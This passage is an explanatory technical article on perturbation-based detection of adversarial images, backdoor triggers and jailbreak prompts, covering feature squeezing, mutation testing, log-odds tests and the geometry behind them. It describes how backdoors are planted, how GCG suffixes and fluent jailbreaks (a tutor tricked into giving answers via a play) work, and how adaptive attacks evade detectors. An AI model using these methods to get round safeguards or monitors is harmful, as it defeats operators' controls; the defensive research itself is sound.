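# Detecting Manipulated Inputs by How a Model's Output Reacts to Perturbation

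## What a perturbation test is and what it looks for

A perturbation test checks whether an input to a machine-learning model has been manipulated. The model's operator makes altered copies of an incoming image, recording or prompt, runs the model on them, and flags the input if the output reacts in an unusual way. The operator does not need to know what the attack looks like, but does need access to the model, some extra computing time, and usually a sample of ordinary inputs that shows what a usual reaction is. Researchers first built such tests for image classifiers and later for speech models and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

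A perturbation test measures local sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when the input changes within a stated neighborhood, such as "no pixel moves by more than 3% of its range" or "at most one character in ten changes". Adversarial images and machine-optimized jailbreak prompts tend to be too unstable. Inputs that carry a backdoor trigger tend to be too stable, meaning the output stays the same under changes that ought to alter it, so a test that looks only for instability will miss most of them.

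### Three kinds of manipulated input

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might shift the pixel values in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to notice, so that a classifier returns "dog". Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define the term formally. If a classifier $C$ gives a natural input $x$ the label $l$, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when $x'$ is close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq l$. Common measures of closeness are the largest change to any one pixel and the Euclidean length of the whole change. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, attacked a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. They let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range, which was enough to cut accuracy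 from 93.8% to 3.91%. Knowing the model's weights helps the attacker, but the attacker changes only the input.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that a model has been trained to respond to with an output the attacker chose. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a harmless example using handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images, relabeled those images as "7", and trained a network on the mixture. The network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the backdoor, and it classified 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. The attacker has to interfere in training and later add the trigger to the input. According to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

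A jailbreak prompt is written or optimized to make a language model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a school's AI homework tutor is instructed to withhold finished answers. A pupil, who controls only the wording of the prompt, asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the tutor writes it. Other jailbreaks append a string of near-gibberish that a program has optimized by swapping tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads as single units. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) distinguishes these from "semantic" jailbreaks like the pupil's, which are fluent text with no short stretch whose removal would stop them from working. This difference matters a lot for tests that damage the prompt.

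### The procedure

Tests for all of these attacks follow the same four steps.

1. Choose a perturbation: random noise or a lighting change for an image, another picture blended into it, character edits or a round trip through another language for a prompt.
2. Run the model on several altered copies of the input.
3. Reduce the outputs to one number that expresses how much they changed or how far they disagree.
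4. Compare that number with a threshold, and flag the input if it falls on the suspicious side.

The main decision in designing a perturbation test is which perturbation to use, and especially how strong to make it. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each of up to 500 handwritten digits per condition and counted how often the label changed. With the smallest alteration, 0.13% of the copies of normal images changed label, compared with 4.86% to 10.41% for adversarial images from four attack methods. With alterations ten times as large, the rates were 6.31% and 17.05% to 27.07%. Adversarial images therefore went from changing label dozens of times as often as normal ones to only about three or four times as often. Images that the network had misclassified without any attack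 were also sensitive, with 3.68% of copies changing label at the smallest alteration. Wang and colleagues count such images as adversarial by definition, but a tester who wants to find attackers cannot, and has to accept that the test will flag some ordinary mistakes.

The number of copies depends mostly on the available compute, since each copy requires another run of the model. Gao and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments but found 10 enough for traffic signs. For language models, where each run takes a lot of compute, *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eight and lost little accuracy with four.

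### Turning outputs into a number

The simplest statistic is the share of copies whose label changes. If $f(x)$ is the label of the original input and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the altered copies, then

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\text{number of copies with } f(x_i) \neq f(x)}{N}.$$

This measure uses only the model's labels, so it works on a commercial service that returns no probabilities. But it is coarse, because with ten copies it can take only eleven values and it misses any shift in the output too small to change a label.

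The shift in logits picks up that smaller movement. A logit is the score a classifier gives a class before scores are turned into probabilities. Roth and colleagues take the class $y$ that the model predicts and a rival class $z$, and measure how far noise $\eta$ moves the gap between their logits:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

Suppose a model scores "cat" 4 points below "dog" before noise is added to an image and 1 point below it afterward. The label is still "dog", but the gap has shrunk by 3 points. Roth and colleagues average this shift over many draws of noise and standardize it against the shifts measured on natural images for the same pair of classes. They flag the input as suspect if the standardized shift toward any rival class exceeds that class's threshold.

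Prediction entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all probability lies on one class and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. Papers define $p_k$ in two ways and do not always distinguish them clearly. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) let $p_k$ be the share of copies that receive label $k$, so $H$ measures disagreement between copies. Gao and colleagues compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for each copy and then average over the copies, which measures how unsure the model is about a typical copy. For example, if ten copies receive ten different labels, each with full confidence, the entropy of the labels is 3.32 bits but the average per-copy entropy is zero.

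A small example shows how the label statistics behave. A classifier labels a picture "cat", and the tester runs it on ten altered copies.

| Labels of the ten copies | Share changed | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cat | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cat, 3 dog, 2 fox | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 10 dog | 1 | 0 |

The entropy in the middle row is $-(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2)$. In the bottom row, every copy has changed from the original label to the same new one. The two statistics give opposite impressions of this picture because entropy ignores the original label.

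Two tests can give opposite results on the 10-0 and 5-3-2 votes. A test for adversarial images that flags a changed share above 0.3 passes the unanimous "cat" vote and flags the split one. A backdoor test that flags entropy below 0.5 does the reverse. These results can both be correct because the tests look for different attacks, and backdoor tests usually perturb the copies much more heavily.

Free text has no labels to count, so tests on prompts compare the responses themselves. Zhang and colleagues turn each of the $N$ responses into a vector and compute the cosine similarity $S_{i,k}$ between every pair. Dividing row $i$ of that table by its sum gives a profile $Q_i$ of how response $i$ resembles all the others. The difference between two profiles is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical:

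$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} .$$

The test flags a prompt if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches the threshold, which was 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5. It also flags a prompt if the model refuses every altered copy, whatever the divergence. Without this rule, the test would miss attacks that the alterations break in every copy, because the refusals resemble one another and the divergence is close to zero.

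A classifier's whole set of class probabilities can be compared in a similar way. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) compare the probabilities before and after a mild spatial change to the image, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They add the result to a second, noise-based score and compare the sum with a threshold.

### Which reaction counts as suspicious

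A model's output can be more or less stable under perturbation for a manipulated input than for a clean one, depending on the attack and the perturbation. Grosse and colleagues found that noise rarely changes the label of an image with a working trigger, and does so less often than for clean test images. They also found that some adversarial perturbations make the output more stable, so a more stable output doesn't by itself show which kind of attack was used.

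The strength of a perturbation can determine whether manipulated inputs react more or less than clean ones. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured how far noise moves the internal representation of an image in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The representations of adversarial images moved slightly less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much more under stronger noise. For speech models, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recordings with a trigger keep their label too well under changes that destroy the content and lose it too easily under changes that preserve the content. Its detector scores both reactions. A claim that some kind of input is "stable" therefore means little unless it specifies the perturbation and its strength.

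### Error rates and attackers

Two rates describe how well a test works at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Gao and colleagues use terms from access control instead. Their false rejection rate is the false positive rate, and their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the test does not flag, or one minus the detection rate.

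Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a test that flags every input catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented two detectors trained on examples to recognize adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of ordinary photographs, which they consider a failure in itself.

Changing the threshold to catch more manipulated inputs usually flags more ordinary ones too. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. STEP averages 0.9792 over seven backdoor attacks. Its average equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold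 where the shares of false alarms and misses are equal, is 4.54%. Neither figure gives the detection rate at the threshold needed by a service that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand ordinary inputs.

All of these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. An oblivious attacker does not know the test exists, while an adaptive attacker knows the test and designs the attack to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the defense is completely specified. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place but not its parameters.

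A detector can perform much worse against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. One of the two detectors that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attack ignored it. When they attacked the defended model directly, every attempt succeeded, with about 10% more distortion. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) therefore treats results against an oblivious attacker only as a sanity check. Failure against such an attacker is more informative than success, because a detector that misses an attack made without knowledge of it will also miss one designed to evade it. Pratap and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they audit jailbreak defenses with publicly circulating prompts that nobody had tuned against those defenses.

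### Measuring the reaction or voting over it

Some defenses alter the input and rerun the model without measuring how the output changes. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. SmoothLLM, as Pratap and colleagues describe it, applies the idea to prompts, using random character edits and a majority vote on whether the responses count as jailbroken. These defenses rely on the manipulation being fragile. If it stops working in most copies, the majority outcome is the safe one. Roth and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe noise as "a probing instrument" rather than a direct means of recovering the right class.

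In the example with ten copies, a vote returns "cat" whether the split is 10-0 or 5-3-2, so it discards the disagreement that a perturbation test would use. The two methods differ more when the input contains a backdoor trigger. If the trigger survives in every copy, the vote returns the attacker's class, while a test for low entropy flags the input because the outputs all agree.

The two kinds of defense also need different evidence. A voting defense succeeds if it lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the output the attacker wants, even if it identifies no attacks. Some systems combine the two. ReACT-CLIP, for example, uses its measurement to decide which images to correct and leaves the model's answer unchanged for the rest.

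## Why manipulated inputs react differently from ordinary ones

A perturbation test works only if ordinary inputs react predictably. This condition is fairly easy to meet with image classifiers, because visible random noise usually leaves a correct label unchanged, even though an attacker can change the same label with an invisible perturbation. This difference has a geometric cause, which also helps explain why backdoor triggers survive noise.

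### Random noise and the harmful direction

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from this point. An attacker who can work out the direction to the boundary needs a change of length $r$ to reach it.

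Random noise moves the point in a random direction, which can be represented by a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of the vector's components add up to 1, and all components have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The vector's component toward the boundary therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1/55, which puts the random direction at roughly 89 degrees to the direction toward the boundary. Nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so a random step has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as a step aimed directly at the boundary to cross it.

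Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this factor also holds, up to a constant, for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Their result also covers an attacker who can choose the best combination of $m$ random directions, and who needs a change of about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is only 10, so an attacker with even this limited choice needs a far smaller change than pure noise does. In their tests of four image networks on 1,000 images each, the average distances were within 10% of the prediction for every $m$ they tried, down to 1% of $d$.

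For pure noise, the proof sets a strict condition on the boundary, which may bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is at least $5d$ times $r$, or about 15,000 times $r$ for a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of real boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where two boundaries met, but they did not measure the curvature in all directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) provides more direct evidence. It derives the $\sqrt{d}$ factor for linear classifiers under the kinds of noise that perturbation tests use, and the resulting bounds accurately predicted how much noise deep image networks tolerate.

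### How often noise crosses a boundary

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every color value. Its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its component toward a flat boundary is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of noisy copies that cross a boundary at distance $r$ is therefore

$$\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives this share for $\sigma = 0.1$, with color values running from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image the noise has a length of about 5.5 in every row.

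| Distance to a flat boundary | Share of noisy copies that cross it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% |

An image only half a unit from the boundary will almost never change label, although the noise moves it eleven times that far.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula in reverse to turn an error rate into a distance. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, it must also mislabel some image only 0.23 away from the clean one, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. They checked whether neural networks, which are not linear, follow the same rule. For each test image they found the $\sigma$ that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes many small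 steps toward a wrong label and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance to the nearest error they found was, for most images, close to what a flat boundary would predict, so no strange boundary shape is needed to explain adversarial examples.

The rule estimates the distance to one wrong region at a time. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The rule estimated a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and an attack aimed at that class reached it at 0.189. But an attack that could pick any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

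Part of the argument holds without assuming that the error region has a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all the error regions containing a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary leaves the copies farthest from an error. So if any model mislabels 1% of the copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This guarantee does not cover the clean image at the center of the copies.

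Inferring from a nearby error that random noise will produce visible errors is less safe than the reverse inference. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that in some settings the chance of a random perturbation causing an error shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. With the flat boundary, for example, if the noise keeps a fixed total length $L$ while $d$ grows, each component shrinks to about $L/\sqrt{d}$, and the chance of crossing falls to $\Phi(-r\sqrt{d}/L)$. A tester using random noise to check whether an image is open to attack might then need an impossible number of noisy copies. In another setting the paper describes, the chance stays above a positive constant however large the dimension. A perturbation test also has an easier purpose, which is to detect whether someone has already attacked the image.

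### Why noise disturbs an adversarial image

None of this yet explains why adversarial images are unstable. If an attack pushed an image deep into the wrong region, the image would keep its wrong label when noise is added, for the same geometric reason.

Some attacks do not push that far. DeepFool looks for the shortest path to the nearest boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty, which stops falling once the wrong class leads by a margin the attacker sets. With a margin of zero, the penalty stops falling at the boundary, so the attack stops just past it. The first row of the table then applies, and noise removes the wrong label in almost half of the copies.

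Roth and colleagues showed that this cannot be the whole explanation. Their default attack, PGD with a fixed limit on each pixel, can continue past the boundary. On the straight line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the label changed on average 43% of the way along. They then measured the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, using DeepFool with an extra search to hit the boundary exactly. The average was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones. If all boundaries were flat, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ would change the label of about 9% of noisy copies at the natural distance and 3% at the adversarial one, whereas tests for adversarial images rely on adversarial labels changing more often than natural ones.

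Adversarial images reacted differently because of how the model classified the points around them. Roth and colleagues plotted the average probability of the original class on planes through each adversarial image. One axis followed the adversarial change, and the other followed a random perpendicular vector of about the same length. The original class grew more probable on both sides of the adversarial image. They describe the wrong label as occupying a cone surrounded by the original class.

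An adversarial image can sit inside a narrow cone and still be farther from a boundary than a natural image, because the figure of 0.37 is the distance to the boundary in the direction where it is closest, while the plots show what happens in typical directions after a much longer step. Under the limit of 8/255 per color value, an adversarial change to a CIFAR-10 image can be up to 1.74 long, nearly five times 0.37. Most steps of that length from a point near a flat boundary stay inside the region, but many steps from inside a cone leave it.

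The cone also explains why logits help detect manipulated inputs. If the gap between two logits were a linear function of the image, noise would not change it on average, whether or not the input was adversarial. The log-odds detector of Roth and colleagues measures a consistent shift toward the original class, and such a shift can only come from curvature.

Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit, meaning they tune the change to the exact pixel values of one image. Adding noise to an adversarial image gives the same picture as adding the adversarial change to a noisy natural image, because the order doesn't matter. The attacker computed the change for the clean image, so it works less well on a noisy version. The model's output then shifts back toward the original class, since the adversarial image is still very close to its source. On average, its distance to the source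 was 0.075 times its distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

Under weak to moderate noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest, so adding noise is not enough to restore the original classification. Roth and colleagues leave open what causes the cones and which kinds of network have them, so a tester should measure the effect on the network in use before relying on it.

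### Why noise leaves a trigger working

Grosse and colleagues tested whether backdoored inputs are also unstable under noise and found that they are stable, an effect they call backdoor smoothing. It was reasonable to expect instability, because a photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner is still almost entirely a photograph of a dog. If the network labels it "cat", the image should lie close to the dog region, where a little noise would change the label back.

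Their measure, $W$ for "wobbliness", is the vote entropy from the ten-copy example, computed over copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With few copies the scores were too low on average and widely spread, but they settled at about 250 copies per input, the number used in the main experiments. When the noise was as weak as $\sigma = 0.01$, the scores of clean images no longer varied, as one would expect if such weak noise changes no labels.

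Grosse and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray images of clothing, and stamped triggers into the lower right corner of images. They poisoned 15% of the training images in some experiments and about 250 out of more than 50,000 in others. They first compared 25 clean Fashion-MNIST images with 25 carrying a trigger that worked 99% of the time. Noise changed the labels of many clean images but rarely changed those of triggered ones, and the contrast was clearest under weak noise. When they stamped images with a pattern the network had never seen in training, the scores were similar to those of clean images, so a stamp alone was not enough to keep the output stable.

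The effect was stronger for triggers that worked better. The correlation between a trigger's success rate and the average $W$ of the images carrying it was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across 79 combinations of trigger and target class on Fashion-MNIST. This fits the idea that a well-learned trigger makes the rest of the image irrelevant.

Grosse and colleagues tested how well the measure separates the two kinds of input by comparing the $W$ scores of a clean batch of images with those of a second batch. They used the Levene test, which checks whether two sets of scores have equal variance. The area under the ROC curve for recognizing a batch with a working trigger was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

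These figures apply to batches, which makes them less useful for screening inputs than they appear. The test compares how much the scores vary within a batch, and this cannot be measured for a single image. A service that receives one suspicious photograph cannot use the test unless it also has other images with the same trigger.

Grosse and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% accuracy on clean images, because they worried that overfitting might affect smoothness. The same type of network reached 91.8% when they trained it fully. A network that misclassifies four in ten clean images probably gives unstable predictions on many others, which would widen the gap between clean and triggered images. Low accuracy cannot be the full explanation, because the Fashion-MNIST networks reached about 90% and still showed the effect. But the size of the gap for a well-trained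 network on color photographs is still an open question.

### What a stable output can identify

Grosse and colleagues also asked whether anything other than a trigger produces the same stability. They first tried universal perturbations, which are single patterns, computed after training, that cause errors when added to many images. The area under the curve was 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST, which is close to chance. It was 0.05 on CIFAR-10, far below chance, because the scores varied more with the perturbation than without it. Grosse and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They note that a universal perturbation, unlike a trigger, does not have to send every image to the same class.

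Their other control, which does have that property, uses patterns from Neural Cleanse. This defense looks for backdoors by computing, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. Grosse and colleagues generated such patterns for both clean and backdoored networks and added them to clean test images. The Levene test flagged all of them as triggers. The patterns also sent 100% of a separate set of images to the intended class, although nobody had used the patterns in training. A stable output therefore does not prove that a network contains a backdoor.

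In a network that contains a backdoor, some of these patterns may activate it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor as a direction in the network's internal representation, which they find by subtracting the average representation of clean images from that of triggered ones. They pushed the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% at six-tenths of the distance that the trigger moves an image, came close to 100% at the full distance, and stayed there beyond it. A working trigger therefore moves an image well past the point where the label changes, and noise would have to undo much of that movement to restore the original label.

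Abad and colleagues then optimized new patterns to push images along the same direction, changing each color value by at most 32/255. These patterns produced the attacker's class in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, the network and the kind of backdoor. Neural Cleanse may have found patterns like these in the backdoored networks, but the clean networks had no backdoor.

Many triggers change an image only slightly, so a small perturbation that exactly reversed the trigger would restore the correct label. Yet the trigger survives random perturbations of the same size. This would be impossible in a space of few dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions almost no random perturbation resembles the reversal, just as almost none resembles an attack on a natural image.

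An unusually stable output is evidence that some pattern in the input outweighs everything else in it. It cannot show intent, or whether someone planted the pattern during training or computed it afterward. The pattern's origin may not matter much to an operator who only wants to block a suspicious input, since both kinds of pattern are attacks, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to discard the model.

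### Optimized suffixes and fluent requests

Overfitting also applies to text, even though a character can't be changed faintly the way a pixel can. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method for producing gibberish suffixes, searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". It scores each candidate exactly as written, without considering whether similar strings would also work, so it doesn't favor suffixes that still work after being edited. Changing one character can also replace a token with several different ones, so a small change to the text can be a larger change to the model's input.

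The measurements fit this account. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters cut its success rate below 1% for some kinds of edit. They idealize this fragility as a k-unstable suffix, which always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. Real suffixes fail more gradually. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, fitted a curve for the language model Llama 2 that falls from about 30% success with no changes to 4% after six, then levels off slightly above 1%. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that blocking a single route inside the model, from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the answer, consistently made GCG attacks fail.

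A fluent jailbreak, such as the pupil's request for a play, works through its meaning, which is spread across many words. A language model can still understand the request after a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that prompts from PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request in ordinary language until the model complies, withstand more character changes than GCG suffixes do. Pratap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about semantic jailbreaks in general. Character noise has almost no chance of breaking the attack in any given copy, so a vote over the copies returns what the model would have done without the defense.

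The tester could change more characters in the prompt. With enough changes, the pupil's request would become unreadable and stop working, but so would an honest question about the homework.

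## Testing an image for an adversarial perturbation

Tests for adversarial images differ mainly in how much of the model's output they use. The simplest use only the label. Others use the class probabilities or the logits, and the most demanding compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. More detailed output lets a test detect weaker reactions but requires more access to the model. Except where noted, the results below are for oblivious attackers.

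### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies the image instead of adding noise to it. A color photograph normally has 256 levels for each color value, far more than people need to recognize its contents, and an attack can hide in the differences between neighboring levels. The paper uses three "squeezers" to remove this kind of detail. Rounding each value to 5 bits leaves 32 levels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated odd pixels. Non-local means replaces each patch with an average of similar patches elsewhere in the image. Squeezing should barely change the model's output for an ordinary photograph, but it should remove the detail that an adversarial image's wrong label depends on.

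The score is the largest change in the class probabilities $p$ that any squeezer $q_j$ produces:

$$s(x) = \max_j \lVert p(x) - p(q_j(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes, which lies between 0 and 2. If squeezing lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 1.4. Xu and colleagues take the maximum because each squeezer undoes different attacks. For each attack on CIFAR-10 that changed a few pixels a lot, the median filter with a 2 × 2 window caught between 84% and 100% of the images, while rounding to 5 bits caught at most 10%. The drawback is that the maximum also picks out whichever squeezer does the most damage to an ordinary image.

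They set the threshold using only ordinary images, at a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. A high threshold is a sign that the squeezer is too strong. Rounding to a single bit hardly affects handwritten digits, which are almost black and white already, so the threshold could be as low as 0.0005, and the test caught 90% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same rounding changed the model's output so much on ordinary photographs that the threshold had to be 1.9997, and the test caught only 1.3% of attacks.

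Comparing the model's outputs on the original and squeezed images is safer than trusting the squeezed image's label alone. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that the image looks evenly gray but one-bit rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture they choose. Comparing the outputs reveals this attack because the output changes completely.

The best combination for CIFAR-10 used all three squeezers and caught 84.5% of successful attacks, averaged over eleven attack settings, with a false positive rate of 4.93%. The detector caught every image from the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimizes the Euclidean length of the change, but 55% of those from the basic iterative method, a form of PGD, and only 21% of those from a one-step gradient attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the last two attacks evade the squeezers because they make larger changes. This explanation fits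 the one-step attack, whose changes had an average length of 0.86, but not the iterative method, whose changes averaged 0.37. Another Carlini–Wagner variant made larger changes than the iterative method, averaging 0.45, yet the detector caught 98% of its images. It is therefore unclear why the detector misses so many iterative attacks. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks also evade the combined detector.

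ReACT-CLIP, the 2026 detector described earlier, makes a similar comparison but uses a mild spatial change instead of a filter.

### Counting label changes

A service that returns only labels rules out feature squeezing, but a tester can still count how often the label changes. Wang and colleagues turn the share $\kappa(x)$ into a test that decides as it goes how many altered copies it needs. The tester picks a low rate of label changes $p_0$, typical of normal images, and a higher rate $p_1$. After $n$ copies, $c$ of which changed label, the ratio

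$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{c} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-c}$$

expresses how much better the higher rate explains the count. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test flags the image once $R$ reaches 19 and passes it once $R$ falls to 1/19.

Suppose $p_0$ is 0.2 and $p_1$ is 0.4. Each changed label doubles $R$, and each unchanged one multiplies it by 0.75. Five changed labels in a row are enough to flag an image, and eleven unchanged ones in a row to pass it. Only images with a mix of changed and unchanged labels need many copies. The average in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 46.5 copies.

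The test caught between 55% and 77% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack and the settings, and flagged about 2% of the normal ones. The detection rate was modest partly because normal images were not very stable. Even with the smallest alteration, the average share of changed labels could have been as high as 24% for normal images, compared with 54% to 69% for three of the attacks.

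The test flagged about 88% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack, a higher rate than for any of the attacks. The 2% false positive rate excludes these images because Wang and colleagues define a normal image as one that the network labels correctly. If a network labeled 900 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, then at the reported rates the test would flag 18 of those 900 and 88 of the 100 mistakes. An operator looking for attackers would get 106 false alarms, a false positive rate of nearly 11%. Some operators might still want those alarms, since the network's label is wrong in most of these cases.

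### Measuring the change in confidence

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2019) add Gaussian noise to an image many times and record the relative change in the predicted class's score each time. They keep 17 points from the distribution of these changes, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. An average would hide the difference between an image whose confidence drops slightly in every noisy copy and one whose confidence drops sharply in only a few. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the 17 numbers to separate normal images from adversarial ones. Unlike feature squeezing, this test must be trained on examples of attacks.

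Huang and colleagues derive the strength of the noise from the flat-boundary formula. If an adversarial image lies at distance $r$ from the boundary, a share $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ of its noisy copies cross back. When this share is at least $1/m$, the chance that at least one of $m$ copies crosses is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^m \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 63\% .$$

For 50 copies, the share has to be 2%, so $r$ can be up to about 2.05 times $\sigma$. For CIFAR-10 they set $\sigma = 0.05$, which makes the limit about 0.10. In their measurements, the detection rate held steady until the adversarial change reached roughly this length, then declined steadily.

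The limit is conservative because it is based on the assumption that the boundary passes through the original image, in which case noise would have to undo the whole attack. The test caught 98.7% of Carlini–Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5%, even though their average change was 0.29, nearly three times the limit. These images probably lay just past the boundary, much closer to it than to the original image.

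The 98.7% detection rate also depended on retraining the image classifier with noisy images to make its output on ordinary inputs more stable. Retraining lowered accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Without it the detection rate was 77.1%, so an operator who cannot change the model should expect a rate closer to that. Even without retraining, the test separated adversarial images from ordinary ones somewhat better than the best single squeezer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.957 compared with 0.916 for Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10.

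The detector, which learns from examples, still caught 95% of the Carlini–Wagner images when it was trained on images from the basic iterative method instead, so it can detect an attack it has not seen. Huang and colleagues also tried four adaptive attacks, but they ran the most direct one, which optimizes against the detector itself, only on handwritten digits.

### The log-odds test

The test of Roth and colleagues uses logits, so it can detect a reaction too small to change the label. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of the two classes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The test starts from the quantity $g_{y,z}(x,\eta)$ defined earlier, which is the change that noise $\eta$ causes in the difference between the logits of the predicted class $y$ and a rival class $z$.

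Noise moves some gaps more than others even in natural images. The tester therefore measures the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the shift over natural images of class $y$ and many draws of noise. The standardized score of a new image is

$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ stands for the average over noisy copies. Each pair of classes has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$. The test flags the image if the score for any rival class reaches its threshold:

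$$\max_{z \neq y}\,\{\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\} \ge 0 .$$

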